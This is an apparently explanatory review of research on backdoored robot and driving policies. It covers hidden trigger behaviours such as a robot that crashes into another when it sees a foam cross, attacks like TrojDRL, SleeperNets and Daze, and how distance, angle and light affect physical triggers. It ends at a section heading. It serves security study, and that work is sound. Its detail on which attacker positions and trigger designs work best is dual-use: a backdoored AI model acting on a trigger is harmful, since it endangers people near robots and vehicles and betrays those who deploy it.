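# Do backdoor triggers survive the move from simulation and datasets to real robots and vehicles?

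## Backdoors in control policies and the gap between simulator and robot

A backdoor in a robot's control policy is a hidden behaviour that the policy learns in training and shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small wheeled robot that waits at a model intersection until a second robot has crossed. When a plus-shaped piece of foam hangs in the first robot's view, it drives forward and hits the second. It learned both behaviours in a simulator, where the trigger was just a cross in a computed depth image.

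Most research on backdoors in control policies tests them only in simulation. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists three software platforms, MuJoCo, Safety-Gymnasium and LIBERO, among those on which researchers have demonstrated such backdoors. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, say that work on backdoors in reinforcement learning has stayed almost exclusively in simulation. In simulation, the trigger is an edit to data. A physical trigger is an object in a room or on a road, or sometimes a position of the robot itself. If it is an object, the policy sees it through a camera, at varying distances and in varying light. Researchers have to test on the physical machine whether the hidden behaviour still appears.

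### Policies, triggers and success rates

A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. At each time step the robot receives an observation (a camera image, a laser scan, its own joint angles) and the policy returns an action, such as a pair of wheel speeds. In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error. The robot receives a numerical reward at each step, like the 200 points the intersection robot earned for reaching the far side or the 100 it lost for a collision. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over time. Other policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, large models that map camera images and a written or spoken instruction to robot actions, mostly learn this way.

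The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings, and the observation is the part that the sensors deliver. Much of the backdoor literature writes $s$ for both. This matters little in a video game, where the agent sees the screen and the attacker can edit it, but it matters more on a robot, whose sensors an attacker can only partly reach.

Write $\pi$ for a policy from untampered training, $\pi^+$ for the backdoored one, and $a^+$ for the target action, the thing the attacker wants the robot to do. The trigger function $\delta$ takes a normal state $s$ and returns the same state with the trigger in it. The attacker wants, for every normal state $s$,

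$$\pi^+(s) \approx \pi(s) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi^+(\delta(s)) = a^+.$$

Huang and colleagues state the goal in nearly this form. Rathbun and colleagues loosen the left-hand condition, requiring only that $|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)|$ be small on average, where $V$ is the return a policy can expect from $s$ in the untampered task. A backdoored robot may therefore take a different path across the intersection as long as it scores as well. Rathbun and colleagues also relax the right-hand condition for continuous commands, since no policy hits an exact wheel speed every time. An action counts as a hit if every component is within 0.2 of the target, where commands range from −1 to 1.

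The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the target behaviour occurs, but studies define a case differently. Rathbun and colleagues average over triggered states in their simulator results. Huang and colleagues count physical trials in which the robot carried out the target behaviour after its camera had seen the trigger. The two measures are not interchangeable, because a policy that picks the target action in nine frames out of ten might crash the robot every time or might recover in the tenth frame.

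Clean performance is how well the backdoored policy does its intended task without the trigger, measured as a return or as the share of successful runs. The poisoning rate, often written $\beta$, is the share of training data or training steps that the attacker alters. False activation occurs when the policy shows the target behaviour without the trigger. The theory in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* rules out false activation by requiring that triggered states never coincide with normal ones. An attacker who controls the simulator can ensure this in simulation, but can only assume it holds on a public road.

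Most of the difficulty with physical triggers comes from $\delta$. In software, $\delta$ is a few lines of code that can change the same pixels in the same way every time. On hardware, an attacker instead puts up a physical object, such as a piece of foam, and its effect on the policy's input depends on the camera, lighting, angle and distance.

### Three attacks from simulation

Three attacks are the usual baselines. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) added a 3×3-pixel patch to the corner of Atari frames and, whenever the patch was present, set the reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. It altered as little as 0.025% of the training states. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) reduced the share to 0.003% of training steps by tampering only when the wrong action would harm the agent most, using trigger patterns fitted to the individual state. *SleeperNets*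 (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) altered some of each training episode's states and rewards after the episode ended, based on how it had gone.

SleeperNets gives a theoretical reason for waiting. If an attacker adds a fixed bonus for the target action, the agent can still learn to ignore the trigger when doing so leads to enough reward later on. The bonus can also lead the agent to take detours to collect it, which hurts its ordinary performance. Rathbun and colleagues construct two small decision problems in which these failures occur however large the bonus is. Their own method subtracts an estimate of the future return from the reward in triggered states, so that only taking the target action matters there. They prove that, with exact values, an optimal policy for the tampered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is also optimal for the original task.

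That proof covers only the task as the attacker has written it, with $\delta$ applied exactly, and does not guarantee that the attack will work through a camera. TrojDRL's patch is the clearest example of the problem, because it stays in the same corner of the frame whatever the agent does, while a real object moves across the image when the robot turns. Huang and colleagues later trained versions of all three attacks for a TurtleBot3, a small research robot with a camera and a laser scanner, and ran them on the physical robot.

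### Who could tamper

*Safety in Embodied AI* divides attackers into those who manipulate the training process and those who only poison the data. In practice, attackers get this access from their position in the supply chain.

An attacker who only contributes data has the least access to training. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, point out that developers of self-driving cars commonly send their images to outside annotation services, and that a malicious vendor or annotator could slip in altered samples without knowing what algorithm the customer will use. The car steers by the lane detector's output, though the detector is not itself a policy. *BAFFLE* (2022) applies the same idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed log of past experience. It also notes that attacks on online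 training, where the agent learns by acting, often assume an attacker who can break into the environment or the training process.

A malicious simulator developer does not need to break in, because the victim installs the software willingly. Kiourti and colleagues had already considered a supplier of a tampered training environment, who could alter states and rewards but not the agent's actions. The 2026 simulator paper gives the attacker even less control. Robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take in actions and return states, and the user's own code often computes the reward. In that case, the developer could neither see nor change the reward, which rules out all three of the attacks above. Rathbun and Lin's group devised an attack, named Daze, that works without access to the reward.

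The model supplier has the most control. In TrojDRL, by Kiourti and colleagues, the stronger attacker is an outside company that runs the whole training job and can alter states, actions and rewards. The paper also mentions pretrained weights from online sources as another way a backdoor could be introduced. This concern has become more common with VLA models, because robotics teams often fine-tune a base model that someone else trained. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) studies backdoors in such base models that are designed to persist after the customer fine-tunes them.

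How believable these positions are depends on the attack. SleeperNets assumes an intruder on the training computer who can access the agent's stored experience. Someone with that much access could perhaps just replace the finished policy. The annotator and the simulator developer don't need to break in, and their triggers are the ones that start out as edited or simulated data.

### Why robots learn in simulators, and what changes outside

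Reinforcement learning often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect on a physical robot, and its random exploration can be dangerous there (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*). Simulators remove both problems. Current simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, according to Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, and they can repeat an experiment exactly, which a real robot cannot.

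The price is that every simulator is an approximation. Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that people tend to run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is what that difference costs a given policy:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|,$$

where $J$ is the expected return. A policy can have a small performance gap in a crude simulator if it happens not to depend on what the simulator gets wrong. $J$ scores the proper task, though, so a small performance gap gives no information about whether a hidden trigger has come across too.

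Simulated images look different from real ones. Fast simulators often model the camera as an ideal pinhole and leave out lens flare, colour fringing and the distortion that a rolling shutter produces when the robot moves. Textures and lighting are also simpler than in a real room. Many simulators add Gaussian noise of a fixed size, while real sensor noise varies with temperature, motion, light and surface, and is correlated from one moment to the next. Depth cameras, which the intersection robot used, lose data in structured patches around the edges of objects.

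The robot's body also differs from the simulated one. Real joints flex and have play in them, friction changes with speed, and a draining battery lowers the torque that the motors can give. Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded torque at once, while real motors lag. Their electronics add some hundreds of microseconds of further delay, and messages between components arrive late or get lost. Real robots may also have protective limits that the simulator lacked.

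*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) divides the gap between simulator and robot into observation mismatch and interaction mismatch, and describes friction, contact and actuator delay as harder to eliminate than errors in the robot's geometry or calibration. For a backdoor with a visual trigger, observation mismatch affects whether the policy recognises the trigger, while interaction mismatch affects whether the target action produces the behaviour the attacker wanted. A sluggish motor would probably disrupt a crude action such as driving forward at full speed less than a precise grasp, so in the experiments with mobile robots, failure to recognise the trigger is likely to be a bigger problem for the attacker than poor execution of the action.

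Engineers can improve the simulator, but the commonest remedy accepts that it is wrong and varies it. This is domain randomization. In the notation of Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, the policy's adjustable parameters are $\theta$ and the simulator's settings are $\xi$: masses, friction, motor delays, sensor noise, colours, lights, the position of the camera. Ordinary training maximises the return $J(\theta, \xi)$ for one choice of $\xi$. Domain randomization draws $\xi$ afresh from a distribution $p(\xi)$, typically once per episode, and maximises the average,

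$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big].$$

Tobin and colleagues suggest that if a simulator varies enough, the real world may look to the model like just another variation. They trained a detector to locate simple shapes on a table, using only crude renderings with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. Its average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated training data. The detector was still accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp. Muratore and colleagues trace what was arguably the first transfer of this sort to 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors while it learned. If an attacker works inside a randomized simulator, the randomization can also vary the trigger, which might weaken it or make it more robust.

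### Three routes to a physical trigger

Papers disagree on how well physical triggers work. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey, treats real-world objects as a separate class of trigger and credits them with "model-agnostic activation in physical deployment". *State Backdoor* (2026) says that visible triggers have poor robustness in real settings because surroundings vary. Neither claim is strong evidence, because the survey summarizes the whole class in one table cell and *State Backdoor* proposes a competing method. The papers disagree partly because "physical trigger" covers three different kinds of experiment.

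In the edited-image route, the attacker pastes a picture of an object into training images, and the real object must later activate the backdoor. Han and colleagues edited a pair of traffic cones into road photographs, altered the lane markings in the annotations, and then put real cones in front of real vehicles. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used shapeless blotches instead, so that mud on the road or the lens could activate the backdoor from many viewpoints. Only the trigger is artificial in these photographs, so the gap is narrower than with a simulator. A gap remains because a pasted cone may not have the shading, blur or perspective of a real cone on the road.

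Transfer from a simulator is harder because the policy learned in an entirely synthetic world, so the trigger, the scenery and the robot's body all change at once in the real test. The foam cross and the printed floor patches that Huang and colleagues laid in front of their TurtleBot3 are both examples. If such an attack fails on hardware, the policy may no longer recognise the trigger, the motors may not carry out the command, or the policy may have trouble with the real world in general. Running the policy on the same robot without the trigger helps to separate general trouble from the other two causes.

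In the demonstration route, somebody operates a real robot with the trigger already in the scene, records what the robot should do in response, and adds the recordings to the training set. The policy then runs on the same kind of robot, usually with the same cameras. *State Backdoor* uses only the robot arm's starting pose as its trigger, which can be set on the physical arm before recording begins. It reports success rates above 90% across five VLA models and five real-world tasks. High success by this route is evidence that a policy can learn a physical cue and act on it, which matters for anyone who trains on other people's demonstrations. Only the edited-image and simulator routes test whether a trigger transfers to a real robot, because in the demonstration route the trigger is physical from the start.

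## What it means for a trigger to survive

A physical trigger does harm only if several conditions hold. At the model intersection, the foam cross must hang where the first robot's camera points, the depth image must contain it, the policy must output full speed ahead, the motors must receive that command, and the second robot must be in the way. A trigger survives the move to hardware to the extent that all these conditions still hold there. Most published success rates cover only some of them.

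### A chain of five links

1. The trigger is in view: it lies within the sensor's field and range, and nothing blocks it. (If the trigger is a robot pose, the robot is in that pose.)
2. The sensor records it: the reading contains a usable trace, which glare, blur or missing depth data can wipe out.
3. The policy responds: it outputs the target action, or something close enough to count.
4. The control stack, the software between policy and motors that limits speed, smooths commands and prevents collisions, lets the command through.
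5. The intended harm follows, such as a crash or a dropped load.

Write $q$ for the chance that a link holds, given that every earlier link held. Then

$$P(\text{harm through the trigger}) = q_{\text{view}} \cdot q_{\text{record}} \cdot q_{\text{respond}} \cdot q_{\text{pass}} \cdot q_{\text{harm}}.$$

Because each factor already takes the earlier links as given, the product is exact even when the links depend on one another.

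In an example with invented numbers, a robot always faces the trigger and always crashes if it carries out the target action. Its camera records the trigger in 95% of encounters, the policy responds in 80% of those, and the control stack passes 90% of the resulting commands. About 68% of encounters therefore end in a crash (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684). Someone who tested only the policy would report 80%, while someone who tested the whole robot would report 68% and could not tell from that number whether the camera, the policy or the control stack had failed in the other encounters.

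It can be hard to tell whether a trigger failed because the sensor did not record it or because the policy did not respond to it. If sunlight washes out half of a printed pattern and the robot drives on as normal, either could be the cause. Saving the sensor data helps, because an experimenter can then check whether the trigger is visible in the recorded frames.

Rathbun and colleagues' simulator figures cover only the third link, because their software inserts the trigger directly into the state. Huang and colleagues' TurtleBot3 rate also includes the control stack, but it does not measure whether the robot would have come across the patch.

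A backdoor attack can look much more successful when scored partway through a task than when scored at the end. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, trained VLA models to pick up a trigger object and put it on a plate, whatever the instruction was. They split 500 simulated episodes into approach, grasp, lift, release and stable placement. Under every attack they compared, the arm nearly always approached the trigger, so an older attack called GoBA would look almost completely successful if scored on the arm's first movement. But GoBA's completion rate dropped by 49.8 percentage points between lift and release, and only 7.6% of episodes ended with the object in place. For cars, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the strict definition, counting an attack as successful only if the model's error leads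 to a failure of the whole system.

### One frame or a whole encounter

A robot's camera takes many pictures of a trigger as the robot passes it. The chance that the model responds to the trigger in a single picture (per-frame success) can differ greatly from the chance that the trigger causes harm during the whole pass (per-encounter success).

Sometimes one activation is enough for an attack to succeed, as when a gripper opens and drops its load. If a trigger has a chance $p$ of activating in each frame, and the frames are independent, its chance of activating at least once in an encounter of $n$ frames is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.3$ and ten frames, this is 97%, so a trigger that fails in most frames would still work in almost every encounter.

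Real frames are rarely independent, though. At 20 frames a second, ten frames last half a second, and the light and viewing angle hardly change. If the frames are fully correlated, they all succeed or all fail, and the per-encounter chance stays at 30%. Most encounters probably fall between full correlation and independence. If ten frames are equivalent to two independent ones, the chance is 51%.

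Other harms need a sustained response, such as a steering command that lasts until the car has left its lane. If the behaviour takes ten activations in a row and each has a 0.9 chance, the attack succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, when frames are independent. Correlation helps the attacker here, raising the probability to 90% when frames are fully correlated. A per-frame rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many activations the harm requires and how correlated the frames are.

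Research on altered traffic signs shows how much an attack's success rate at single moments can differ from its effect over a whole approach. These signs carry patterns that fool an ordinary, untampered detector, so they are not backdoors, but the same calculation applies to backdoors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that three of four commercial car models keep a detected sign in memory until the car passes the sign's location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, but a false sign has to be detected only once. With five such moments and a 50% chance of success at each, hiding works 3% of the time and a false sign works 97% of the time. The average success rate also doesn't show where on the approach an attack works. In the paper's example,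 an attack that always fails over half of the approach and always succeeds over the other half averages 50%, but it never hides a sign and always produces a false one.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), tested whether detection errors changed how a car drove. The researchers filmed printed stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often detectors missed them, and fed those rates into a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control. The strongest existing attack made its detector miss the sign in 71.2% of cases on average, but the simulated car never ran the stop line. Its tracker dropped a sign only after the detector had missed it for several frames in a row, and the misses were too scattered at the distances where the car had to begin braking. The researchers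 then designed attacks for those distances. One of these, on another detector, had an average miss rate of 62.3% but sent the car over the line in all ten runs at 35 miles per hour.

### Two controls

Researchers who run trials only with the trigger present cannot tell a working trigger from false activation or from a robot that performs its task poorly.

An experimenter measures false activation by running the backdoored policy without the trigger and counting the target behaviour in the same way. In Rathbun and colleagues' second hardware task, for example, a Fetch robot carried a ball on a plate, and the target action was to accelerate while turning left. The robot accelerated with and without the trigger, so only the turning is evidence of a backdoor.

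False activations also add up over time. In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) gave a simulated four-legged robot a backdoor triggered by the feel of a patch of small stones underfoot. The robot's planner chose the harmful target in 61 of 80 samples from the patch. It also did so in 7 of 160 samples without the trigger, six of them after incidental events such as a knock against a wall. *StepTrigger* notes that 61 of 80 is a rate for single samples, and that the backdoor has repeated chances to activate as the robot crosses the patch. The same reasoning applies to false activations. At the rate of 6 in 80 for incidental events, ten independent samples would produce at least one false activation 54% of the time, so someone might notice the backdoor before an attacker used it.

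Ordinary failure is the bigger problem for untargeted attacks, which aim only to spoil the task. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define the untargeted success rate as one minus the task success rate, and warn that a failure may come from the model's own limits as well as from the attack. Their own backdoored arm completed 60% of its tasks with no trigger present, so the formula would give an attack success rate of 40% even without the trigger.

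As a control, Huang, Chen and colleagues placed the trigger object in front of an unpoisoned OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model, in simulation. The model failed 21% to 56% of its tasks, depending on the test suite. Published results for the same model without the object imply failure rates of 12% to 46%, so most of these failures would probably have happened anyway, though the test conditions may have differed. On a real arm, their backdoored policy failed 90% of tasks with the trigger and 40% without it. On the longest task, it failed 70% of the time without the trigger, so an attack could raise the failure rate by at most 30 percentage points.

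A targeted measure avoids most of this problem, because a robot is unlikely to put the wrong cup on the right plate by accident. The same arm completed the attacker's task in 57.5% of triggered trials, which is stronger evidence of a backdoor than the 90% figure.

### What a few trials can show

Hardware trials are slow, and many robot experiments report ten or twenty. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express the resulting uncertainty. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the exact version, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, excludes only the true success rates that give less than a 2.5% chance of $k$ or more successes, or less than a 2.5% chance of $k$ or fewer. When every trial succeeds, the lower end of the interval is $0.025^{1/n}$.

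| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88% to 100% |
| 46 of 80 | 57.5% | 46% to 68% |

Nine successes in ten trials are thus consistent with a trigger that works little more than half the time. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a range of 60% to 98% for the same count, using the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually a little narrower. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports up to 10 successes in 10 trials on one of its arms, which is good evidence that the backdoor works on the hardware but weak evidence that it works 95% of the time. The row for 0 of 10 applies to false activations, where ten runs without one do not rule out a rate of 30%.

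Comparisons need far more data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one would take about 356 trials per policy. Rankings by task or lighting condition therefore call for caution. Huang, Chen and colleagues saw 8 hijacks in 20 trials on one real-arm task and 14 in 20 on another, but the exact intervals for those counts, 19% to 64% and 46% to 88%, overlap widely. For the same reason, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) asks authors to report the number of trials as well as the percentage.

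All these intervals assume independent trials under the same conditions. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the exact interval to certify policies in simulation, meets this assumption by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Laboratories can seldom do this. Thirty runs past the same poster on the same afternoon may show precisely how that poster performs in that light, but they don't show how it would perform in other placements.

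### Measuring the loss in transfer

An attack's success rate on hardware does not show how much weaker the attack became in the move from simulation. A trigger that works in 60% of real trials may have worked in 95% of simulated ones, or in no more than 60% because the policy learned it poorly. To separate these cases, an experimenter needs to measure the attack success rate of the same trained policy in simulation and on the robot, in matched scenes and with the same definition of success. The difference between the two rates is the loss in transfer.

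Robotics researchers already do this for ordinary tasks. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) pair each real trial with a simulated copy of the same scene. They estimate the simulator's bias by averaging $Y_i - f_i$, where $Y_i$ is the real outcome and $f_i$ the simulated one. Pairing also reduces the noise when the same scenes tend to succeed or fail both in simulation and in reality.

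Applying a standard discount to simulated results cannot replace pairing simulated and real tests, because the gap between the two varies in size and even in direction. *DREAM* (2026) ran identical policies on a robot and in a reconstruction of its workspace, and simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success. *X2Real* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded 70% of the time at a real task involving a pair of glasses and a wooden shelf but never succeeded in the simulated version.

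For a backdoor, the pair should include the runs without a trigger. Let $A$ be the attack success rate and $F$ the false activation rate. The loss that belongs to the trigger is then

$$(A_{\text{sim}} - F_{\text{sim}}) - (A_{\text{real}} - F_{\text{real}}).$$

Suppose the target behaviour appears in 95% of triggered runs and 1% of normal runs in simulation, but in 60% of triggered runs and 10% of normal runs on the robot. The rate in triggered runs falls by 35 percentage points, but the trigger's effect, measured as the difference between the triggered and normal rates, falls by 44 points, from 94 to 50.

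Success rates in the backdoor literature can be mistaken for matched comparisons between simulation and hardware. Rathbun and colleagues list rates of 92.3% and 93.2% under the heading of real-world environments, but these come from simulated versions of their two robot tasks. Their hardware evidence consists of recorded speeds from two runs per task, along with videos, and includes no success rate. Huang, Chen and colleagues used the same base model in both settings and report success rates of 80.3% on average in simulation and 57.5% on a robot arm. However, they trained the two policies on different demonstrations and tested them on different tasks, so the 23-point difference does not show how much less effective the trigger was on hardware.

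## What distance, angle and light do to a visual trigger

A real trigger's appearance varies, so a backdoored model has to respond to versions that may never have appeared in its training data. Much of this variation comes from the camera, and one part of it can be calculated with simple geometry.

### From an object to a few pixels

In the simplest model of a camera, light passes through a single point onto a flat sensor. An object of width $W$ that faces the camera from a distance $Z$ covers

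$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Many reinforcement-learning policies take images only 84 pixels wide, a size that became common in work on Atari games. If the camera has a horizontal field of view of 60° (an assumption, but an ordinary one), then $f = 42/\tan 30° \approx 72.7$. A square sign 20 cm wide spans about 14.5 pixels at 1 m, 4.8 at 3 m and 2.9 at 5 m. Its area shrinks from about 210 pixels to 8.

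Those figures are for an upright sign that faces the camera. If the sign turns away by an angle $\theta$, its width in the image shrinks to roughly $\cos\theta$ times its original value, which is called foreshortening. The sign appears about half as wide at 60° and a quarter as wide at 75°.

A patch on the floor appears much smaller. For a level camera at height $h$, a point on the floor at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ pixels below the middle of the image. A patch of length $L$ therefore covers about $fhL/Z^2$ pixels from its near edge to its far edge, so its height in the image falls with the square of the distance. With the camera 15 cm above the floor, as on a small wheeled robot, a 20 cm patch at 1 m is only about 2 pixels tall.

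| Distance | Upright, facing the camera | Upright, turned by 60° | Flat on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 14.5 × 14.5 | 7.3 × 14.5 | 14.5 × 2.2 |
| 3 m | 4.8 × 4.8 | 2.4 × 4.8 | 4.8 × 0.2 |
| 5 m | 2.9 × 2.9 | 1.5 × 2.9 | 2.9 × 0.1 |

*Width × height in pixels of a 20 cm square in the 84-pixel image.*

A pixel that the trigger only partly fills records a mixture of trigger and background. At 3 m, the floor patch fills at most a quarter of a pixel's height, so a white patch on a grey floor brightens the pixel by no more than a quarter of the difference between white and grey. Downsampling, in which software shrinks the camera's picture to the size the policy takes, has a similar effect.

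As distance increases, fine detail disappears before the outline does. If the sign carries a four-by-four chessboard, each square is 3.6 pixels wide at 1 m, 1.2 at 3 m and 0.7 at 5 m, where the pattern blends into grey. A plain white sign of the same size would still appear at 5 m as a bright spot three pixels across.

### Light, motion and obstruction

The value a camera records for each colour channel is roughly the sign's reflectance times the illumination times the exposure, up to a ceiling of 255. In strong sun, a white trigger and a pale wall can both reach the ceiling, so the contrast between them disappears. In dim light, that contrast may be lost in the sensor's noise. Automatic exposure compensates when the whole scene brightens or darkens, but it helps less with a trigger in shadow beside a bright window. Lamps also have a tint, which white balance only partly corrects, so a red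 sticker can come out orange or brown.

Motion adds blur. If a robot turns at $\omega$ radians per second while the shutter is open for $t$ seconds, a point near the middle of the image smears over about $f\omega t$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. For a turn of one radian per second and an exposure of 1/30 of a second, the smear is 2.4 pixels, which is a sixth of the sign's width at 1 m but most of its width at 5 m. A chair leg or a fold in the cloth can also hide part of the trigger, which is probably worse for a model that relies on one small detail than for one that relies on the overall shape.

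### Faces, and the earrings that failed

The most detailed measurements of these effects come from image classifiers, which give a picture one label, and object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around things. Neither is a control policy, and no robot acted on the output in any of the experiments below. Many of the models also take larger images. In a picture 640 pixels wide with the same field of view, the 20 cm sign would still span 22 pixels at 5 m. Newer models have replaced the ones tested before 2025, but the optics has not changed.

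Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, most of which show the volunteer wearing one of seven trigger objects. They trained face classifiers on data in which a quarter of the pictures showed the trigger and were labeled as one target person. The attack success rate is the share of new trigger photographs that the classifier assigned to that person. A classifier without a backdoor assigned about 10% of them to that person, which is chance for ten people.

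| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

*Attack success rates on three types of face classifier.*

Position explains the earrings' poor results better than size does, since the tattoos were about as small. When Wenger and colleagues edited the photographs to move the earrings to the middle of the face, success on VGG16 rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck, success fell to 81% and 72%. Their classifiers had started from networks already trained on faces, which rely mostly on the centre of the face. A trigger can therefore be clearly visible and still fail because the model makes little use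 of that part of the image.

Some of the 85% for earrings on DenseNet is probably false activation. That model's accuracy on ordinary faces had dropped to 63%, and the group found that classifiers with an earring backdoor tended to assign misclassified ordinary faces to the target person.

Blur, compression and noise did little to weaken the larger triggers. Sunglasses and the bandana kept a high success rate even when image quality was poor enough to lower accuracy on ordinary faces. But the photographs were mostly well-lit headshots taken from the front, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of distance or steep angles.

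The same tolerance can let other objects activate a backdoor trained on a natural object. The researchers photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, and more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor only about 20% of the time, and just one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it. The sunglasses backdoor was this selective because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

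### Distance and angle, measured

*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varied distance and angle separately, using a backdoor that makes an object detector either report many objects that are not there or miss real ones. The study compared four fixed patterns with a real basketball as triggers, at five angles between 15° and 165° and at five distances from 1 to 5 m, with 100 consecutive video frames at each. The success rate is the share of frames in which the attack worked.

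| Trigger | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Angle, 15° to 165°* | | | | | |
| Cat picture | 15% | 64% | 93% | 62% | 15% |
| Chessboard | 17% | 67% | 93% | 66% | 15% |
| Basketball picture | 15% | 55% | 95% | 60% | 14% |
| Random pattern | 5% | 18% | 88% | 17% | 6% |
| Real basketball | 58% | 85% | 92% | 86% | 60% |
| *Distance, 1 m to 5 m* | | | | | |
| Cat picture | 52% | 84% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
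| Chessboard | 54% | 83% | 32% | 5% | 0% |
| Basketball picture | 54% | 90% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Random pattern | 61% | 72% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Real basketball | 54% | 96% | 98% | 87% | 41% |

The random pattern weakened first with distance, as expected if its fine detail averages out. Foreshortening probably explains much of the difference across angles, because a flat print looks narrower as the camera moves to the side while a ball keeps its outline. But foreshortening cannot explain why the ball also dropped to about 60% at the most extreme angles.

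The real ball's advantage over the fixed patterns may come from its shape, from more varied training pictures, or from both. For the ball, Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on basketballs that an image generator had drawn into the pictures in many slightly different forms, whereas each fixed pattern looked the same throughout training.

Every trigger worked less well at the nearest position than at the next nearest. One possible reason is that the trigger looked larger up close than it had in training, where it filled an eighth of the picture's width. A basketball fills that much of the width at about 1.7 m from a camera with a 60° field of view.

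Other experiments also suggest that a trigger works less well when it appears larger or smaller than it did in training. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a 50-pixel patch in the corner of 640-pixel images. The trigger succeeded 87% of the time when the test patch was the same size, and less often when they shrank or enlarged it. Position mattered even more. Patches of 10 to 40 pixels succeeded only about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions in the image. These tests used edited images and no camera, but a trigger that appeared in only one corner during training mostly failed elsewhere, which is a bad sign for fixed corner patches like the one in TrojDRL.

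*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness in a backdoor that hides people from a detector when they wear a T-shirt with a printed face. On edited images, triggers of a fixed size between 20 and 120 pixels hid 31% to 50% of the people, while a trigger scaled to each person's size hid 86%.

They then tested the shirt in a rendered 3D world, where they could change one condition at a time. The table shows how often the detector missed the wearer with a comparison backdoor and with their own, which they had also trained on deliberately distorted triggers.

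| Condition | Comparison backdoor | Hardened backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 2 m | 92% | 100% |
| Distance 7 m | 17% | 83% |
| Distance 12 m | 13% | 79% |
| Facing the camera | 92% | 100% |
| Turned by 30° | 21% | 75% |
| Turned by 60° | 4% | 29% |
| Dim light | 4% | 88% |
| Medium light | 79% | 96% |
| Bright light | 8% | 58% |

All these rates are multiples of 1/24, which suggests about 24 images per condition, so only the large differences are informative. Distance and angle greatly weakened the comparison backdoor, and even the hardened one lost most of its effect at 60°, although half of the shirt's width was still visible.

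Finally, Qian and colleagues printed a real shirt and filmed nine phone videos, in a corridor and on a roof, in sun and rain. The backdoor hardened against distortion hid the wearer in 36% to 78% of cases, averaging 60% over the nine videos. The comparison backdoor averaged 8%, and a detector with no backdoor missed the person 2% of the time. The hardened backdoor had scored 81% on edited images. Those images showed different scenes from the videos, so the 21-point drop is not a paired measurement, but it shows that a hardened backdoor could still do noticeably worse on real cloth.

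### A trigger made of two objects

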